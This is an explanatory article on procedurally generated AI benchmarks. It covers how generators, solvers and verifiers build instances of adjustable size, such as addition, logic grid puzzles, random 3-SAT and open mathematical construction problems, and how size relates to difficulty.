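# Procedurally generated benchmarks with adjustable instance size

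## What a generated benchmark is

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of hundreds or thousands of questions that people write or collect, publish, and use to test every model. A procedurally generated benchmark instead uses a program, called a generator, that produces a new question each time it runs, along with the answer or a way to check answers. Users can set the size of the question, such as how many digits the numbers have or how many facts a deduction needs. The models tested today are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text.

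### Why fixed test sets wear out

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which can include published test sets. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, end up in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score overstates its skill. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact copies from copies with small changes, such as a synonym or an extra phrase in front. Outsiders can rarely check for either, because many developers keep their training data private. Some test makers put marker strings in their files so that developers can filter those files out, but this helps only if developers look for the markers.

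Fixed questions also become too easy as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest recorded result and too close together to rank. Its index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the statistical error of that gap, and saturation counts as high when the gap is less than about six tenths of the error. By this measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Templated questions did no better either, which is not very surprising, since new names and numbers do not make a question harder.

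A third weakness is that a fixed set may have very few questions at the difficulty that matters. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks based on which models solve it, then looked for gaps in the difficulty scale where a benchmark has no questions. They proved that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark can miss the improvement entirely, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Filling such a gap in a fixed set means writing new questions of the right difficulty, while a generator can produce them with a change of setting, provided that the setting controls difficulty.

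### Addition as a running example

The addition of two numbers with d digits each is about the simplest case. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, used it at Google to test models from 2025 such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A generator and a checker in the style of theirs take a few lines:

```
generate(d, seed):
    start the random number source at seed
    A = random whole number from 10^(d-1) to 10^d - 1
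    B = random whole number from 10^(d-1) to 10^d - 1
    question = "What is {A} + {B}? Write just the answer."
    answer = A + B
    return question, answer

check(response, answer):
    remove all commas from response
    return True if any unbroken run of digits equals answer
```

Two possible results, one small and one larger:

| d | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | What is 47 + 85? Write just the answer. | 132 |
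| 12 | What is 582913046771 + 349207865518? Write just the answer. | 932120912289 |

Each row is an instance, and all the instances that follow these rules form a task family. The number of digits, d, is the size parameter. The sentence with its two slots is the template. A starting number, called the seed, determines the computer's random numbers, so anyone who runs `generate(12, 7)` with the same program gets the same sum. A different seed gives a different sum.

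The line that computes A + B is the solver, and `check` is the verifier. The difference matters when a question has many right answers, though hardly at all for addition. In one planning puzzle from *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025), the answer is a list of actions that reaches a goal, and the two necessary actions can be done in either order. A verifier for such a puzzle can follow the proposed plan and test whether it reaches the goal, without being able to find a plan itself.

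Even the verifier for addition requires choices about which responses to accept. When the sum is 1234, the rule used by Bie and colleagues accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" because one of the two numbers is right. It rejects "1 234" because of the space.

Larger generators have more settings. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is a suite for reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It defines each instance as a function of the task, a level from 1 to 15, two rules for weighing arguments, and a seed. In the same notation, an addition instance is x = G(d, s). The suite also includes a fixed set of 1,440 instances, two for each combination of task, level and rules, so that different laboratories can compare models on identical questions while the generator continues to supply new ones.

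An instance's difficulty is how likely models are to fail it, which may or may not rise with its size. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more reliably when their length was a multiple of three. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the pattern of carries also mattered. Three versions of a model scored 96.8 to 100% on sums in which a carry runs through a long chain of digits, but 65.6 to 73.8% on sums whose digits merely suggest such a chain.

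How a model is allowed to answer also affects the result. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens, or word pieces, that a model may write. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximal reasoning; for multiplication the figures were 14.2% and 97.8%.

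A tight token budget can undo the benefit. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) let a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reason step by step within 1,536 tokens. It solved none of 20 sums with 20-digit numbers, and in 19 cases it hit the token limit before reaching a final answer. This score of zero therefore doesn't separate errors in addition from running out of tokens.

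### Filling slots, sampling from rules, asking a model

Researchers use the word "generated" for practices that have little in common. One is slot filling, which starts from questions that people have already written. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They marked the names and numbers as variables, gave each a range, and added conditions, such as requiring a division to come out whole. They then generated 50 questions from each template, for 5,000 in total.

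*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) contains a template of this sort about a large fish with remoras, smaller fish that cling to it. The problem is to find the remoras' total length as a percentage of the large fish's length. The program picks a ratio of 4, 5, 10, 20 or 25 and makes the large fish that many times as long as all its remoras together, so the answer is always 100 divided by the ratio. One possible version has a 20-foot shark with six 4-inch remoras, which gives 10%. The same steps solve every version, whatever the numbers.

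A program that samples from formal rules builds the whole problem without starting from an existing question. Addition problems can be generated this way, as can those in DyVal, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey. DyVal's program draws a random network of quantities that depend on one another and turns it into a written question whose answer is the value at the root. More nodes and links make the problem larger. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) also randomises the rules of the planning world, along with its objects and goals, so two instances may differ in both their content and the steps that solve them.

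The remaining method is to have a language model write the questions. *GSM-Plus* (2024) prompted GPT-4 to rewrite a given problem and then answer its own version. This allows more variety than rules do, but there is no solver to guarantee that the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues report that about 10% of the samples in LatestEval, a reading test that language models help to write, were unfaithful to the source text or impossible to answer.

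Some benchmarks are mixed cases, in which a language model helps write the generator and ordinary code produces the instances. According to *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), GPT-4 wrote the 7,473 templates in TemplateGSM, and a program filled them to make about 7.47 million problems. For *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 proposed more than 2,000 games, and the researchers kept 474 of them as runnable programs with five difficulty levels each.

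From here on, "generated benchmark" means a benchmark that creates questions by filling slots in templates or sampling from rules, and uses a program to determine which answers are correct. The term excludes questions that a language model writes one at a time.

### From bAbI to current suites

The approach is older than today's language models. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook released the bAbI tasks, 20 small tests of reading and reasoning, together with the code that generates them. Following the example of software testing, they designed each task to check one skill in the simplest possible way. A simulation moves characters and objects about as in a text adventure, turns the events into short sentences, and looks up the answer in its record of the world. One task states that John is in the playground and that John picked up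 the football, then asks where the football is. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, presented Procgen, 16 video games from OpenAI in which a program lays out every level, with an easy and a hard setting. Suites for language models have since grown quickly. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) supplies more than 100 generators with verifiers, and *RLVE* (2025) introduces 400 similar environments. Much of this growth serves training as well as testing, because a program that checks answers can also automatically reward a model for correct ones.

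### What evaluators use generators for

The most direct use of a generated benchmark is to find the problem size at which a model begins to fail. Bie and colleagues generated 100 sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits and plotted accuracy against length. Every model that had to add without running code fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run short programs, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same design, with up to 100 sums per length. A fixed set with a handful of long sums could show that errors occur, but it would provide little evidence of the length at which they begin.

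Generators also let researchers test models on larger instances than any in the training data, an idea that goes back to early experiments with short training sequences and longer test sequences. Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 25,600 sums with numbers of at most 12 digits. The model scored 91.5% on new sums within that range, 13.0% on sums with 13 to 20 digits, and zero on sums with 21 to 30 digits. Testing only on short sums would have made it seem that the model had nearly learned to add.

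The same work shows why a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. An AI agent wrote extra components directly into the weights of two small models, without training them, and the modified models solved every test sum up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that the design can fail when the digits in each of five to eight neighbouring columns sum to 9. With random digits, a column sums to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five starts at any given place about once in 100,000. Random sampling will almost never produce the failure, so an evaluator who wants to see it has to construct such sums deliberately.

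The third use is to detect memorisation. A fresh instance is one that the generator made after the model's training, or that nobody has published. There are so many possible sums at 12 digits that a random one is almost certainly new to the model. Cobbe and colleagues used Procgen to show that results on fixed instances can be misleading. They trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, and the agents became competent at the first several. Tests on random sequences from the same generator showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

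Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared scores on the original GSM8K questions and their variants, and for 21 of 25 models the original score was on the high side of the range of variant scores. They offer contamination as one explanation, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) has since re-examined the result. Scores can also drop because the new variants are harder, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the comparison needs variants of equal difficulty.

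A model can't have memorized a freshly generated instance, but it may have trained on other instances from the same task family. When Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using ArgGYM's verifiers to provide the reward, the share of unseen instances it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%.

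## How a generator produces an instance and checks the answer

The addition generator gets its answer in a single line, because any computer can add. Most task families take more work. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, set out a full procedure for a suite of 44 tasks, among them Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Its main steps are:

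```
run(model, settings, seed):
    problem = sample(settings, seed)
    solutions = find_solutions(problem)
    if there are no solutions:
        skip this problem
    prompt = write_as_text(problem)
    reply = model(prompt)
    answer = parse(reply)
    return True if answer is one of the solutions
```

The `sample` step produces the hidden structure, such as a grid, a graph or a set of equations. The model receives only a description of this structure in words or symbols.

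### Three ways to get a reliable answer

A generator can compute the answer forward by writing a random problem and running a solver on it. Addition tasks work this way, as do two tasks in Reasoning Core, the suite by Lacombe and colleagues. One fills a table with random entries and runs a database query over it, and the other writes a random Python program and records what it prints. A bug in the solver can make the answer wrong. *AlgoWorlds* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems, uses algorithms that are proven correct, but the programs that implement them could still contain bugs, so an independent algorithm rechecks the recorded best solutions. All 240 problems passed this check.

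A generator can also choose a solution first and build the question around it. For a system of equations, Reasoning Core starts from random whole numbers, say x = 3 and y = 5. Adding the second equation to the first gives x + y = 8, and adding twice this new equation to y = 5 gives 2x + 3y = 21. The generator gives the model only these last two equations. Every step is reversible, so x = 3, y = 5 is still the only solution, and the generator doesn't have to solve the system to find it.

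Planting a solution usually guarantees only that at least one exists. There may be others, and a checker that compares answers only with the planted one would mark a different valid answer wrong.

The third method is to rely on a verifier alone. In *ASP-Bench* (2026), a set of logic-programming problems, each problem has a Python script that accepts any solution that meets the constraints. This helps when a problem has many solutions. In the N-Queens puzzle, for example, the solver must place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two attack each other. There are 92 solutions on an ordinary 8 × 8 board and 14,200 on a 12 × 12 board. Srivastava and colleagues list every solution and accept any of them, and their boards stop at 12 × 12. A verifier that checks rows, columns and diagonals would work on far larger boards without a list.

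Such a verifier needs the whole object as input. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) includes the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short round trip through a set of cities. The model must give the complete route, because it could guess a plausible length without finding any route. But a verifier alone doesn't establish that a valid answer exists, which is how unsolvable River Crossing puzzles ended up in a well-known test of reasoning models.

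### A three-house puzzle

Logic grid puzzles combine a planted solution with a check that it is the only one. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of them, from two houses with two attributes each up to six houses with six. In their three-house example, every house has a different resident, drink and hobby. The generator first fills the grid at random:

| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
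|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

It then lists all true statements of certain types, such as who lives in which house, who lives directly to the left of whom, and which drink goes with which hobby. Even this small grid has dozens of them, and together they give the solution away. So the generator tries to delete them one at a time:

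```
make_puzzle(houses, attributes, seed):
    solution = random grid
    clues = all true statements about the solution
    for each clue, in random order:
        if the other remaining clues allow only one solution:
            delete the clue
    return clues, solution
```

The check uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together or proves that there is none. The planted grid always fits the clues, so the solver only has to look for a different grid that also fits. Deleting clues can only add solutions, so a clue that was necessary early on stays necessary, and one pass through the list is enough.

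Six clues survive in the example. With no clues at all, there are 3! × 3! × 3! = 216 possible grids. The table gives the number of grids that fit when just one of the six clues is missing:

| Clue | Solutions without it |
|---|---|
| Arnold does not live in house 1 | 2 |
| Eric drinks milk | 2 |
| The photographer does not live in house 1 | 2 |
| The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker | 12 |
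| Arnold drinks water | 2 |
| The milk drinker does not live in house 2 | 3 |

With all six clues, the solution follows in a few steps. The milk drinker has someone to the left, so can't live in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. So Eric, who drinks milk, lives in house 3, and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold can't live in house 1, so he lives in house 2 and drinks water. That leaves house 1 for Peter, who drinks tea. The photographer doesn't live in house 1 either, so must live in house 3.

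None of the six clues can be removed, but six is not the smallest possible number. Suppose the generator had kept the clue "The gardener lives in house 1". The cook must have a neighbour on the right, so the cook would be in house 2 and the milk drinker in house 3. The clues about where the photographer and the milk drinker do not live would then be unnecessary, leaving five clues. The order of deletion therefore affects both the number of clues and the reasoning needed to solve the puzzle. Lin and colleagues make simple clues that state a position more likely to be considered for deletion, so more indirect clues remain.

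*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) instead searches for ten true clues that together leave only the planted solution, then prunes them.

### Rejecting bad candidates

Puzzles written by hand can easily have more than one solution. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) considered 77 published puzzles and dropped eight as defective, including seven whose clues allowed more than one solution. *SymStep* (2026) found two such puzzles in its own benchmark, but only by running an automatic check.

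Some generators try to repair a puzzle with more than one solution before discarding it. Zandomeneghi, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Taming the Search Space*, built one for Hitori, in which the player blackens cells of a number grid until no number repeats in any row or column. Black cells may not touch along an edge, and the white cells must stay connected. If a new grid has two solutions that differ in only two cells, the program changes a number to rule one of them out. If larger ambiguities remain, it discards the grid. Their generator for Binairo, a puzzle about filling a grid with zeros and ones, deletes values from a complete grid as long as the solution stays unique, so it may stop before reaching the requested number of empty cells.

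A problem with a correct answer can still be useless as a test. *MM-OptBench* (2026) rejects some optimisation problems as trivial, such as certain scheduling problems in which no resource ever runs short. After applying several automatic filters, *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* still removed about 70 games after manual inspection because they were ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable.

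### From structure to text, and from reply to score

Next, the generator turns the structure into text. Lin and colleagues use a template for each type of clue. Reasoning Core also varies the format, so the same graph may appear as a list of links, as a matrix or in a diagram language. Models can learn the patterns that such templates leave in the text, a problem that a later section covers.

Rendering can also lose information. For six of the puzzles from 2019, the clues had a unique solution only when combined with a fact from the opening paragraph. A template that left out that paragraph would make such a puzzle ambiguous, and a solver would not detect this because it runs on the formal version rather than the text.

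The model's reply then has to be in a form that a program can check. Checking free text is unreliable. The addition checker, for example, accepted a reply with two different sums. Lin and colleagues show the model one worked example and ask for the solution in JSON, a standard format for structured data. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* requires the final answer between two fixed tags, which the program finds by exact matching. It also records four outcomes: success, failure, a format error, and running out of turns. A single accuracy figure would combine the last three, although a model that can't follow the format may still be able to solve the problem.

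After an answer is parsed correctly, benchmark designers still have to decide whether to give partial credit. Lin and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right, and report the share of correct cells separately. As puzzles grow, the share of puzzles solved falls faster than the share of correct cells, because there are more cells to get wrong.

### Reasoning Core, a current suite

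The March 2026 version of Reasoning Core has 28 task families. Some concern logic and mathematics, such as deciding whether a set of premises implies a conclusion, or working out which steps of a shuffled proof depend on which others. The rest cover planning, probability, grammar, graphs, sets, tables and computer code. Reasoning Gym, by Stojanovski and colleagues, has over three times as many generators, but many of them produce one specific puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi or the box-pushing game Sokoban. Both of these are planning problems, so Reasoning Core's one planning task, which randomises the rules, could in principle generate them, but a random draw will hardly ever produce either.

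Lacombe and colleagues connected their generators to established programs rather than writing every solver themselves. These programs include the theorem provers Vampire and E, the planner FastDownward and the algebra system SymPy. This makes it practical to randomise the rules, because a general planner can handle actions that nobody anticipated.

Scoring differs by task. In planning tasks, a valid plan gets a lower score if it is long. For probability questions, the score depends on how close the model's probabilities are to the correct ones, and for set questions, it depends on how much the model's set overlaps with the correct set. An average across the suite is therefore not a percentage of correct answers.

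A single number sets the difficulty by controlling several quantities at once, such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. Many of these must be whole numbers, so the generator uses stochastic rounding. For example, it rounds 3.4 to 3 with 60% probability and to 4 with 40% probability. The average over many instances is then 3.4, which lets an evaluator raise the difficulty in small steps. But instances with the same setting can differ in size, so an evaluator who wants to measure accuracy at an exact size has to record the size of each instance. In the software package by Lacombe and colleagues, the user supplies the difficulty number as a "level" when asking for an example.

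Level 3 in one task may not be as hard as level 3 in another, and a higher level may not even be harder than a lower one within the same task. Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 200 questions per task at each of levels 0 and 5. It did worse at level 5 on most tasks, but not all. The next section covers calibration.

The suite also limits how often the same answer may occur within a batch, since a model could otherwise score well on yes-or-no questions by always giving the more common answer. It stops solvers that take too long, and allows more time at higher levels. Lacombe and colleagues warn that a small fraction of instances may still contain errors, for example because the wording doesn't match the formal problem.

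### What limits the size

A size parameter has no theoretical upper limit, but at large sizes the solver may take too long, or the question or its answer may be too long for the model.

The solver's running time matters most for puzzles like the logic grid. Such puzzles are NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows very quickly with the puzzle's size. Even a 6 × 6 puzzle by Lin and colleagues has about 10^17 possible grids. A good solver skips almost all of them, but how many it still has to check depends on the puzzle. Zandomeneghi and colleagues compared SAT solvers with backtracking, a search that fills in cells and undoes its choices when it hits a contradiction, and allowed five seconds per puzzle. On Binairo grids up to 26 × 26, the best SAT solver solved every instance and the best backtracking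 program solved 48.4%.

For Hitori, the result was the reverse. Backtracking solved 99.8% of grids, with sizes up to 54 × 54. The best SAT solver managed 91% of grids up to 16 × 16, 17% of those from 18 × 18 to 26 × 26, and none of the larger ones. The rule that white cells must stay connected is hard to express as simple logical conditions, so the SAT encoding left it out and each proposed solution was tested for it afterwards. For grids from 18 × 18 to 26 × 26, the median number of solver calls was 9,454. A generator's largest size may thus reflect the choice of solver more than the puzzle. If a generator also discards every instance that its solver can't finish in time, the remaining instances are those that suit that solver.

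Other task families are easy to solve at any size, but large instances take too much text. A prompt that describes a graph with 1,000 nodes and a link between every pair must list 499,500 links. In the Tower of Hanoi, the question stays short but the answer grows exponentially, because n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues estimate 12 tokens per move, or 3,060 tokens for 8 disks and 12,276 for 10. At that rate, a model with a budget of 128,000 tokens could write out the moves for at most 13 disks, even without reasoning beforehand.

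Srivastava and colleagues therefore estimate how many tokens each problem needs. If the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit, their program reduces the size parameter to 80% of its value, rounded down, and tries again. This avoids asking for answers that can't fit. But two models with different limits may get problems of different sizes, so comparing their average scores can be unfair to the model with the larger limit.

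### Scoring when nobody knows the best answer

For hard optimisation problems, the best answer may be unknown, but a verifier can still decide whether a submission is valid. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *MathConstruct* for 127 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also scores the quality of valid answers by comparing them with the result of a heuristic, a fast method that finds good solutions but not always the best.

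*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, September 2026) applies the same idea to research mathematics. The benchmark has 69 instances from fourteen families of construction problems. To Zhang's knowledge, the best possible answer is unknown for each instance.

| Family | What the model must construct | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | Many points in a grid with three values per axis, no three in line | 3 |
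| Progression-free sets | Many points in a grid with five or seven values per axis, no three evenly spaced | 3 |
| Corner-free sets | Many cells of a square grid, no three forming a corner with equal arms | 5 |
| Linear-equation-free sets | Many whole numbers up to a limit, none of which solve a given equation together | 5 |
| Schur colourings | A colouring of 1 to N, for large N, in which no colour contains x, y and x + y | 3 |
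| Spherical codes | Many directions in space with a minimum angle between them | 8 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is large | 10 |
| Degree–diameter graphs | A large network with few links per node and short paths | 7 |
| Covering designs | Few groups that together contain every small subset | 3 |
| Matrix multiplication | A method with few multiplications | 3 |
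| Orthogonal Latin squares | Many symbol grids in which any two, laid over each other, give every pair of symbols once | 6 |
| Low-autocorrelation sequences | A sequence of +1 and −1 that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible | 5 |
| Shannon codes | Many codewords that stay distinct when neighbouring symbols look alike | 4 |
| Trifference codes | Many strings of three symbols in which any three strings all differ at some position | 4 |

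The benchmark scores a valid answer by comparing its value, a, with a fixed reference value, h. The relative quality is a/h if larger values are better and h/a if smaller values are better. An invalid or missing answer scores 0. In one instance, the task is to build the largest possible network in which each node has at most four links and any two nodes are at most five links apart. The largest published network has 364 nodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted a valid one with 203, for a relative quality of 203/364, or about 0.56. The overall score is 100 times the average over all 69 instances.

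An answer that beats the reference scores above 1, and a larger improvement scores higher. For 30 instances, the reference is the best published construction, so an answer scoring above 1 would be a candidate for a new mathematical record. For the other 39, the reference is the output of Zhang's own construction and search programs. Better results have already been published for some of these, so an answer scoring above 1 may not be a record.

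If an answer is too long to write out, a model may submit a compact certificate that describes the smaller pieces the answer is built from, as long as the verifier can confirm the size and validity of the whole from them. In one Shannon code instance, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B submitted a set of 343 words of length five and a set of ten words of length two. Joining four words from the first set and two from the second gives a codeword of length 24, so the two sets produce 343^4 × 10^2, or about 1.38 trillion, codewords. The verifier checks that any two words in the same small set remain distinguishable. Two different codewords differ in at least one of their six parts, so they remain distinguishable too, and the verifier doesn't need to list them all.

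Zhang wrote a second verifier with separate code for the mathematical checks, and it accepted every construction that the first had accepted. The formats are strict, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on a trifference code because it wrote the rows as lists of numbers instead of strings of digits. In the right format, the same rows give a valid code with 19,683 words.

Without tools, each model had one attempt per instance and 128,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. Zhang confirmed that an answer as good as the reference fits in this budget for every instance. The longest such answer takes 77,528 tokens, which leaves about 50,000 for reasoning. Scores ranged from 7.55 for a small Qwen model to 91.90 for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

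Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium effort but 43.73 at high effort. At high effort, 32 of its 69 responses used up the token budget before they were complete, and each scored zero. Its valid answers averaged about 0.84 at both settings, although not on the same instances. The lower score is therefore mostly a result of the token budget, and is weak evidence of how well the model constructs mathematical objects when it finishes.

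Three models also took the exam with code execution and web access, two hours per instance and no limit on total tokens:

| Model, high effort | Score without tools | Score with tools | Published records matched with tools, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 143.16 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 119.35 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 180.06 | 23 |

No model beat a published record, with or without tools. The scores above 100 come only from the 39 instances with Zhang's own references. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 27 times the reference on one trifference instance, which accounts for 39 of the model's 180 points. The answer format did not allow a larger code there. On the 58 instances that remain without that one and the Heilbronn family, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead. Matching a record with web access is weak evidence of mathematical ability, since a model can look up the construction.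 The difference between the columns reflects the extra tokens as well as the tools.

Zhang also varied the size within a family and plotted relative quality against it to get a size–quality curve. For networks with at most three links per node, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.89 when paths could be up to 4 links long, 0.95 at 6, 0.66 at 8 and 0.30 at 10. All its networks were valid, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no decline. For cap sets, its quality fell only from 1.00 in six dimensions to 0.97 in twelve. The model combined two copies of a six-dimensional set, a method that also works in larger dimensions.

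These curves rest on only two responses per size, and one per size for networks with up to four links per node. For those networks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.53, 0.98 and 0.15 at path-length limits of 5, 6 and 7. A network that satisfies the limit of 6 also satisfies the limit of 7, so the model would have scored about 0.55 instead of 0.15 by resubmitting its answer for 6.

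## How size and other parameters set the difficulty

The designer of a generator chooses its settings, but only tests on models can show how difficult the resulting instances are. One reason is that "larger" can mean several things:

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | How much text the question takes | A graph described link by link |
| Solution length | How much the model has to write | The moves in the Tower of Hanoi |
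| Dependent steps | How many steps need the result of an earlier step | A carry that runs through many digits |
| Branching | How many options stay open when nothing forces the next step | A Sudoku with few numbers filled in |
| Irrelevant material | How much of the question has no effect on the answer | Unneeded columns in a table |

A single size parameter usually changes some aspects of difficulty and leaves others alone. An extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi adds many moves but no search, because a simple rule determines each move. River Crossing puzzles have shorter solutions but need more search, so the number of disks and the number of passengers don't measure the same kind of difficulty.

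### Random 3-SAT

3-SAT, a well-known problem in computer science, shows how a large instance can be easy. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses. Each clause consists of three claims about different variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true", and at least one of the three must hold. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause or determine that none exist. A generator can build each clause by picking three variables at random and flipping a coin for each to choose between "is true" and "is false".

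A clause rules out only one of the eight combinations of its three variables. Any given assignment of values therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is 2^n(7/8)^m:

| Variables, n | Clauses, m | m/n | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2 | about 5,000 |
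| 20 | 85 | 4.25 | about 12 |
| 20 | 200 | 10 | about 0.000003 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | about 3 × 10^18 |

The hardest formulas cluster near m/n = 4.27, where a random formula is equally likely to have a solution or not. Well below that ratio, so many assignments work that a solver soon finds one, while well above it, the clauses conflict so often that the solver can soon rule out every assignment. Near 4.27, the solver may have to extend many partial assignments a long way before they fail. The formula with 100 variables is five times as large as the others in the table, but a solver can usually solve it with little backtracking.

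The expected number of solutions is only a rough guide to where the threshold lies. Most large formulas have no solution once m/n passes 4.27, but the expected number stays above 1 until m/n reaches about 5.19, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull up the average. The change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable formulas is gradual when n is small and becomes sharp only as n grows.

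*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) both test language models on random 3-SAT formulas. An evaluator can change how much search these formulas require while keeping the wording and the number of variables the same. But if the model only has to say whether a solution exists, a drop in accuracy near the threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable doesn't show that it is searching. A program that only calculated this ratio and answered "yes" below the threshold and "no" above it would be right almost every time on large formulas far from the threshold, and about half the time near it.

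*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) began with the same kind of test, scored by accuracy and related measures, and calls the result an "initial misapprehension". One remedy is to use equal numbers of formulas with and without solutions at each combination of n variables and m clauses, so that the ratio of clauses to variables gives no clue to the answer. Another is to use only formulas that have a solution and ask the model to find one. With 20 variables and 85 clauses, a random assignment satisfies the formula about once in 85,000 tries.

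The formulas that are hard for language models may also differ from those that are hard for solvers. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 15 English and Korean puzzle types, turns such formulas into stories about guilty and innocent suspects. The easy version has 9 suspects and 36 to 54 clauses, and the hard version has 14 suspects and 115 to 170 clauses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 79% of the easy English puzzles and 17% of the hard ones. With 14 suspects there are only 16,384 possible assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. The hard version also has 8 to 12 clauses per variable, far above 4.27, though that threshold doesn't apply directly because every puzzle has exactly one solution and some clauses contain four claims. Still, the model may have struggled more with keeping track of over 100 clauses than with the search. The results can't confirm this,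 because the numbers of suspects and clauses increased together.

### Two measures for logic grids

For the logic grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, Lin and colleagues use the number of possible grids as a measure of size. With N houses and M attributes, each attribute's values can go in N! orders, so there are (N!)^M candidates. This number can differ enormously between puzzles with equally many cells:

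| Houses | Attributes | Cells | Candidate grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 13,824 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 518,400 |

However, difficulty also depends on the clues, which don't affect the number of candidates. The three-house puzzle in the previous section has 216 candidates, but it can be solved from its six clues without guessing. A grid with trillions of candidates would be easy if each clue named the contents of a cell.

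Lin and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the number of conflicts a solver runs into. A conflict occurs when the solver tries a value, reaches a contradiction and has to go back. This measure takes the clues into account, and a puzzle that can be solved by direct deduction may produce no conflicts. But it also depends on the solver. Backtracking and SAT solvers differed widely on the Hitori and Binairo grids described earlier, and a language model may reason differently from both.

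### Changing one dimension at a time

Some generators give each kind of difficulty its own setting. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates logic questions with separate settings for depth, width and the number of distractors. Depth is the number of rules in a chain where each rule leads to the next. Width is the number of extra conditions and alternatives added to those rules. Distractors are extra rules that share terms with the others but don't affect the answer.

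A small example with depth 2 starts from two rules: every striped animal can swim, and every animal that can swim eats fish. Two rounds of widening might turn them into:

- Every animal that has stripes and webbed feet can swim.
- Every animal that can swim eats fish or builds nests.

Together these rules imply that every animal with stripes and webbed feet eats fish or builds nests. If the question adds that no animal builds nests, then "every animal with stripes and webbed feet eats fish" is true and "some animal with stripes and webbed feet does not eat fish" is false. Without that added fact, whether these animals eat fish is unknown. The generator can produce questions with all three answers from the same rules.

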